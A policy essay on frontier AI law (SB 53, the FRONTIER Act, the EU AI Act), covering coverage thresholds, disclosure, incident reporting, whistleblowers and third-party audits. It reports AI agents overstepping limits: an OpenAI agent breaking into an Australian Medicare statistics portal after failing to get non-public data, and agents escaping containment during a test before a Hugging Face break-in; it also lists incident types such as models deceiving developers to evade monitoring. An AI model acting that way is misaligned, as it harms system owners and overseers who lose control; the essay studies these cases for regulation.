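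Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that legislators would have to answer precisely in a statute. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated computing count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that computing count as training? States could answer differently even if their laws used the same threshold, so a company could be covered in one state but not another.

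Deciding coverage by measured capability would avoid many of these problems, since capability is closer to what legislators are worried about. But if a test result brought a developer under the law, the developer would have reason not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about dangerous abilities. It is safer to use capability to decide what an already covered developer must do, as long as the law also requires the test.

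### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should cover companies rather than individual models. Their sample statute would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

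One argument for regulating frontier AI developers, rather than approving each model as a product, is that they resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker's later conduct does not usually make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank's product can become unsafe overnight if the bank manages its affairs badly, so regulators supervise the bank. A frontier developer similarly keeps changing its models, runs them on its own servers and has to protect them continually.

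Some dangers also come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, followed OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during a test. A company-wide duty to secure test environments would address that failure, however much compute went into each agent's model.

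A law that covers companies also does not need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so it is often unclear when one ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to substantially increase its systems' abilities or risks.

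A developer could try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among several companies. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labor law by treating companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening infrastructure against attack, and expect rules for the largest developers would still be necessary.

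Spending thresholds are also hard to measure against. A company such as Google would have to decide which salaries and data centers count as spending on general-purpose AI development, and outsiders could not easily check its decisions. A billion dollars also buys more research in a country with lower wages. As training becomes more efficient, a spending threshold will miss some capable developers, just as a compute threshold will.

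Company-wide duties seem better suited to the risks, but compute remains useful for identifying which companies to cover. The state laws already combine the two by identifying developers by compute and then regulating practices such as internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, also combines compute and money. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a company's finances over the previous 36 months, counted together with those of its affiliates:

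| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both tests to enter a higher tier. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and very large ones would also need a licensed assessor.

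The federal bill's figures are three-year totals, so its revenue test for a large developer averages only about $17 million a year. California's SB 53 requires more than $500 million in a single year. A lab with $100 million of annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill targets a handful of companies and leaves out startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This is mostly true of the higher tiers, but a startup that crossed the 10^26 threshold would still have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have exempted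 such a startup from such duties if its revenue was $50 million or less.

Requiring both tests exempts developers that spend heavily but sell little. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover a company training very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Covering companies that meet either threshold is better suited to preventing catastrophes. A revenue test is meant to protect companies that cannot afford to comply, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an auditor. Low revenue may mean that few people use a developer's products, but it does not make an accident inside the company less likely.

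The bill's definition of an affiliate may leave a smaller gap. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading would exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it could matter if a company put its revenue and its AI spending in separate businesses.

The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but could not lower them below the figures in the statute. The bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it below the statutory figure. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold in either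 direction.

If an agency can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, it cannot extend its reach to smaller companies that way, and those companies can plan accordingly. But the government could not respond quickly if someone found a way to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute. A drafter could let the agency lower the threshold if it publishes its evidence and gives long notice, or shorter notice in an emergency.

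### Four developers under three laws

Four hypothetical developers show how much coverage depends on where a government draws the line. The first is a very large company with many products. The second spends heavily but has almost nothing to sell. The third publishes its model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The fourth downloads a frontier model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for its own customers.

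| Developer | Its own training compute | Revenue per year | AI spending over 36 months | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $45 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Lab with few sales | 3 × 10^26 | $5 million | $12 billion | Systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in the EU | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Frontier developer, lowest tier |
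| Open-weight lab | 8 × 10^25 | $600 million | $3 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuning firm | 10^24 | $40 million | $100 million | No systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The lab with few sales avoids most of the American duties because its revenue is low. It has spent more than the $10 billion required for the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, but its three-year revenue of $15 million keeps it in the lowest. If it never offers its model to outsiders, it does not have to publish a report on the model. Such a company is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing earlier.

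The open-weight lab has enough revenue and spending to be a large developer under either American law, but its model used 20% less training compute than the laws' threshold. The same model used eight times the EU Act's threshold. The lab may have chosen that size for ordinary business reasons, but the American laws give it a reason not to train a slightly larger model.

The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. A similar power in the United States could bring in the open-weight lab, but developers could not be sure before training whether the law would cover them. That uncertainty seems acceptable if the agency must test a model and publish its reasons before using the power.

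### Open weights and modified models

The fine-tuning firm is not covered because the laws mainly regulate whoever did the original training. SB 53 covers developers based on how much compute they used themselves. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For this firm, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and it used 10^24.

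The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the original training run toward a modified model's total, so someone could argue that the fine-tuned model is a frontier model and the firm is its developer. More likely, the original run counts only for the company that carried it out. Even under the broader reading, the firm would be in the lowest tier.

Compute is an especially poor measure of modifications because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The original developer cannot foresee every such change, but whoever makes it knows its purpose. A better test would be whether a modification removes a safeguard or adds a dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" comes close to this, since it depends on whether a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But only companies that are already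 frontier developers have to apply it.

Legislators could exempt open-weight models, treat them like other models or regulate them more strictly. Supporters of an exemption argue that researchers can study a downloaded model without asking its developer's permission, and small companies can build on it without depending on a larger competitor. Those who favor stricter rules say that nobody can recall downloaded copies if the model proves dangerous.

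The EU Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act each apply a single compute threshold to open and closed models. The FRONTIER Act also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that first sold access to a model and later published the weights might have to assess and report on it again. This rule is sensible because it requires a new assessment just before a decision that the developer cannot reverse. It would not apply to the open-weight lab in the table, whose model is below the threshold.

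### Foreign developers

The EU Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The FRONTIER Act would cover entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems broad enough to include a Chinese company that offers a model to American customers.

The duties would be harder to enforce against a foreign company that only publishes weights. Unlike one that sells access through an American office, it may have no revenue or property that a court can reach, and its accounts may not show an American regulator how much it spends on AI. Open weights make its training compute somewhat easier to check, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens usually has to come from the developer.

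Legislators could instead place duties on the domestic companies that host a foreign model or sell access to it. Those companies can test the model and monitor its users, but they cannot describe how its developer trained it or kept it secure. They also cannot stop anyone from running a copy on private computers. A threshold that legally covers a foreign open-weight developer may therefore have little effect unless the developer wants to do business in the country.

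## Deciding what developers must disclose

US frontier AI laws mostly require covered developers to disclose information. Drafters need a reason why a private company owes information to people who have never bought anything from it. The reason they choose affects what the company should disclose and to whom.

The usual reason to make developers disclose information to the public is that they put the public in danger. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, partly so that their neighbors would know. Drivers also endanger strangers, but they don't have to publish anything because the danger from one driver is small and familiar, and a driver needs a license and usually insurance. No US law requires a frontier developer to hold a license or to insure against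 a catastrophe.

A developer has information that nobody else can get, such as its test results and its records of what a model did inside the company. This is a reason to share that information with whoever can act on it, whether that is a government laboratory or the owner of a server that a model has broken into.

Publishing safety plans also matters for consent. A patient can read the leaflet that comes with a medicine and decline to take it, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic. Publishing a safety plan doesn't give people that choice, but it lets voters and legislators judge on everyone's behalf whether to allow the risk, which they can't do if only a regulator sees the plan.

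All the laws let developers withhold some details, because publishing everything would create risks. For example, an exact account of how a company's filters recognize questions about pathogens would help people get past them.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework describes how a large developer manages catastrophic risk. The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require the framework to describe the developer's risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. The framework would also have to cover outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response, and internal governance. A developer would have to publish one within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, whichever is later, and review it annually.

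SB 53 and the RAISE Act require nearly the same disclosures. Bullock notes that parts of the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, copied SB 53 almost word for word. All these measures mainly require a developer to describe what it does, and a vague description can satisfy them.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers submit their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore sees more than an American state usually does, though developers disclose less to the public.

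California law and the FRONTIER Act allow developers to make similar redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Both require developers to describe and justify what they removed and to keep the original for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, which would make excessive redactions much easier to catch.

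The federal bill also allows redactions that protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, so a developer could claim that this exception covers most of the document. The Commerce Department could write standards for how developers justify redactions, but the bill does not require it to.

### Reports on new models

A developer has to publish a report on a new model by its release date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would include basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It would also include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under a safety framework and describe outsiders' role in that assessment. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their reports could contain little more than the basic facts.

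The bill makes an exception when a developer releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, for example to a few companies that will use it to repair their software. The developer could then delay publishing its report until a wider release if it first sent the report to the Commerce Department.

California's SB 53 has a stricter rule against false statements than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also prohibits large developers from making them about whether they follow their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's rule covers only the reports on new models, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. Both excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

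Under the EU code, a model report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market and, for its most capable models, generally updates it at least every six months.

### Models that stay inside the company

The duty to publish a report depends on deployment, so it does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment also excludes giving a model to a third party that is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it.

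California's law and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, partly fill this gap with confidential summaries. Under both, large developers send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, while the federal bill would require the Commerce Department to approve it. New York has a similar duty. The EU code doesn't require a quarterly summary, and its duties depend mostly on a model reaching the European market.

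These summaries can only contain what a developer has looked for. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company's security team did not record the breach for almost two months. A summary sent at the end of June would probably not have mentioned it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make large developers register with the Commerce Department before they develop or operate a frontier model. A privately held company would have to name anyone who owns 5% or more of it.

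*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. The registry would not include a company like Safe Superintelligence if its revenue stayed below the bill's threshold for large developers.

### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
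- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Of the four categories, only the second requires that someone be harmed. SB 53 has the same four categories, but stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum drew a similar contrast between the June federal draft and all three state laws.

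US Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, as well as stolen weights and some dangerous capabilities, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) concerns cyberattacks of every kind. Its reporting duties had not taken effect by November 2026 because the final rule was under White House review, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

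| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State oversight office |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
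| FRONTIER Act as introduced | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; for imminent danger, law enforcement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident.

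A short deadline produces incomplete reports, because a company may need weeks to work out what a model did. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act both deal with this by letting developers add to or amend a report later.

Under the bill, most of what developers report would stay confidential. A release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited a model's escape from its test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the Commerce Department would receive a report of such an incident in confidence, and state attorneys general could also request it. The department's annual report to Congress, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymized, aggregate information.

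### The Medicare portal case

On June 18, 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

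OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote that the agent had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

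The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. By then, three months had passed since the break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

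OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server for at least four weeks before telling the people who could repair it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Both were probably right, because the delay was long but the portal held mostly aggregate statistics.

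None of the laws in the table below governed this incident. The table assumes that each one did, that the agent ran on a covered model, and that OpenAI had all the relevant facts on August 12.

| Rule | Would its definition cover the breach? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, because nobody died or was injured | None |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, for the same reason | None |
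| EU Code of Practice | Only if the breach was "serious" | August 17 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Only if it was a "loss of control" | August 15 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only if the agent tried to evade human oversight | August 19 |

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". A regulator could reasonably apply the term here, because OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend, and the agent got around the portal's blocks. OpenAI could answer that the agent never resisted its developer and that nobody tried to stop it. The clause on deception would not help the regulator, because the agent bypassed the Australian government's controls and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI.

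Even a report on August 15 would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require the department to warn anyone. A drafter could fix this by requiring the developer to notify the owner of an affected system directly, as data-breach laws require companies to notify people whose data they lose. Governments also need to give developers an emergency contact, because a public inbox that staff check once a day is too slow for such a warning.

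Trahan's November revision of the bill would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. Including near misses would probably cover the Medicare breach more clearly than "loss of control" does, because an agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and the incident fell short only in the scale of harm. This depends on how the final text defines a near miss.

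The second change would affect when the reporting period starts. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that never checks its logs would never face a deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. If a regulator decided that ordinary monitoring would have found the breach within two weeks, the report would have been due in early July, more than nine weeks before the email. But it is hard to decide what a company should have noticed among billions of runs, and regulators would be judging with hindsight.

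A reporting system that covers near misses receives many more reports, and aviation shows that such a system can work. NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A similar waiver would give AI developers a reason to report promptly, though it should not cover a company that hides an incident.

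### Employees who speak out

If a developer decides not to report something, its employees may be the only people who can. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough. They said it mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct.

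SB 53 partly answers this complaint. It protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem in other work might have to rely on general labor law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections. New York's general labor law already covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

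The June federal draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considers this a serious defect because state law already protects such reports in California, where most of the relevant employees live. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect someone who told a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to strengthen the provision.

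The FRONTIER Act's transparency section would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report incidents confidentially, though it does not prohibit retaliation. The Commerce Department would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Like the June draft, it gives little protection to someone worried about a danger that breaks no rule.

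None of these protections would clearly have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Services Australia in August. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a foreign agency, and the breach was too small to count as a catastrophic risk. Employers have a legitimate interest in preventing leaks of security details and trade secrets. A law could respect that interest and still protect employees who warn the owner of an affected system, as long as they disclose only what the owner needs to fix the flaw.

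### What the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

These scores depend on the criteria the researchers chose, and a company's practices can be better than those it publishes. The scores are also from before SB 53 took effect. But the gap between 35% and 52% suggests that even the best frameworks omitted measures that a competitor had found practical.

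Bullock writes that, since SB 53 took effect, xAI has complied with it by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. This is one lawyer's reading of one document, but it fits the text of the statute, which requires developers to address a list of subjects without setting a standard for how well they do so.

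A vague framework also makes compliance harder to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Under SB 53, developers write the frameworks they must follow, so they benefit from any ambiguity in them.

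### Is disclosure the right place to start?

Bullock approves of SB 53's light touch and argues that governments need to know how companies handle catastrophic risk before they can regulate it well. Supporters of disclosure laws do not usually claim that publishing a document makes a model safe. The required disclosures cost little, and most large developers already published something similar. Making disclosure a legal duty also stops a company from quietly dropping its framework when a competitor does, and lets the state enforce the requirement.

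Critics can use the same facts against the law. If most companies already published these documents, the law changed little. It also has not brought the least open developer up to the standard of the others if it lets xAI publish a document with little detail. Readers who are not customers have little leverage over a developer, whatever they learn from its documents.

The law on toxic releases partly supports both sides. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following years, although some of the decline came from changes in how factories estimated them. Publicity can therefore affect companies even when the law sets no limit on what they do. But factories had to report pounds of named chemicals, which investors, journalists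 and neighbors could compare, while a safety framework contains almost nothing that readers can compare.

Bullock proposes giving a federal agency power over the quality of what developers disclose. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require it to set minimum requirements for frameworks. New York's financial regulator also has some power to make rules, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. Outside audits would be a further check. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill yet introduced, but said it still had flaws he would like fixed.

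Minimum requirements would help most if they made developers publish facts that outsiders can compare. A regulator could require every large developer to state how many days it tested a model before release, which outside groups had access, how many of its agents' runs it monitors, and how long it took to discover each incident. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and outsiders don't know whether other developers would have found it sooner.

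## Deciding what outsiders must check

Disclosure laws rely on a developer's own account of its conduct, so legislators who want more certainty have someone else check it. In a compliance audit, an outsider determines whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the framework and the developer's practices keep the risk low enough. In a release review, the outsider judges whether one model is safe enough to release.

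The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much it matters what outsiders must check. A compliance auditor would have compared OpenAI's containment of its agents with the company's framework, and might have found no violation if the framework included no specific commitments on containment. Someone assessing adequacy would have examined the containment itself. A release reviewer might never have seen the model, because OpenAI had not released it.

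### Which laws require which check

Illinois chose to require compliance audits. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that SB 315 will also require large developers to publish summaries of their audits. A company that follows a cursory framework will pass this kind of audit, and auditors will have to interpret ambiguous promises like the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

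Two California bills took other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, would have made AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

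The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the AI Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as a reference model or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

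| Law or bill | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | No | No |
| California SB 813 as introduced | No | Voluntary certification | No |
| California AB 1405 as introduced | Rules for auditors only | No | No |
| EU AI Act | AI Office may evaluate | AI Office may evaluate | AI Office may evaluate, but release does not need its approval |
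| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yearly, for large developers | At least every six months, for the largest | No |
| MONITOR Act | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Government approval |

### The FRONTIER Act's verification cycle

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess developers. The department could license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards meet the bill's cost-benefit standard. It would examine models used internally as well as released models.

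The US House of Representatives text sets a timetable for each report. If an IVO delivered one on March 1, the deadlines would be as follows:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| March 15 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
| March 22 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
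| March 31 | The developer sends the department the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| September 1 | The IVO delivers its next report, unless it has chosen a shorter interval |

The department receives the report on the first day, so a developer could not withhold bad findings, though it might still argue for softer wording while the IVO was drafting.

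If an IVO determined between reports that an earlier finding no longer held, for example because a model had shown an unexpected ability, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer would then have 21 days to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO determined that a model's weak safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made its determination, so it could hesitate for a month over ambiguous evidence without missing the deadline.

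The cycle would take a long time to begin. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the department would have until about January 2028 to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO six months later, developers would have until July 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until January 2030. The duty would never begin if no organization qualified for a license.

### Ignoring a recommendation

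A developer could probably reject an IVO's recommendation without paying a penalty. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violating listed duties, which include hiring an IVO, giving it access, responding to its reports and publishing them. None of the listed duties expressly requires a developer to adopt a recommendation. A developer could owe $30 million for sending no response for 30 days, but it would apparently owe no fine if it replied on time that it would take no action.

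A court would probably want clearer words before fining a developer for not adopting an IVO's recommendations, though parts of the bill suggest a duty to act on them. The developer must describe its actions "to implement the corrective actions" that the IVO recommended, which could suggest that it has to take some. The bill also refers to "corrective action obligations" and directs the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that instruction appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, and the list of penalties does not include violations of those rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the original bill does not mention a duty to adopt recommendations either.

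A developer that ignored the IVO would still face some risk. The government could fine it if it lied about what it had done or broke a promise in its own framework. The government could also order another assessment to see whether the developer had acted. The public would see the recommendations in the redacted report but might not learn whether the developer had fixed the problems, because the bill does not require anyone to publish the IVO's later opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

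In July, Fathom asked for the government to have the power to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The revision that Trahan summarized in November would add corrective orders, guarantee access for evaluators, and let the government assign evaluators to developers. The effect of these changes depends on the final text, particularly on how serious a deficiency must be before the government can order a correction. The power to issue corrective orders seems the most important change, because without it companies may not fix the problems that even an excellent assessment finds.

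### Auditors who depend on their clients

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. At the December panel that Keith covered, Representative Fiefia said Utah legislators are considering this problem as they decide whether to make audits mandatory.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and often paid them less than a proper audit cost. The researchers followed 473 plants for two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year,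 these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. This clustering is a useful sign of a corrupted audit, because accurate readings would be spread more evenly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

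The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show precisely how much each one contributed. The experiment also involved readings that a second team could check by measuring again. Two competent assessors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so biased judgments would be harder to detect in AI than false readings were in Gujarat.

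Who pays also seems to matter for financial ratings, which involve more judgment. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging companies, because its ratings rose.

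A famous auditing failure is Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, so an honest but unwelcome opinion could have cost it both fees. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and creating a board to inspect audit firms. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But the finding suggests that auditors need inspection even though their profession is mature and has detailed standards.

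The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these protections. A compliance auditor and a developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. It could also order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the second team did in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its IVO and could replace one it considered too strict, which puts pressure on IVOs to be lenient. Having the government assign IVOs, as in the November revision, would remove much of that pressure. Paying them from a common fund, financed by a fee on each covered developer, would remove more.

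### Too few qualified verifiers

An IVO may have very few clients, because only the largest developers would have to hire one. If six developers qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. It would be hard to call such an organization independent of the AI industry, even if it owned no shares in any developer.

A small market also makes it hard to punish bad work. If the Commerce Department revoked one of three licenses, the other two IVOs would have to take on 50% more clients. Accounting has faced this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms. In 2005 federal prosecutors chose not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought they feared that a trial would leave only three.

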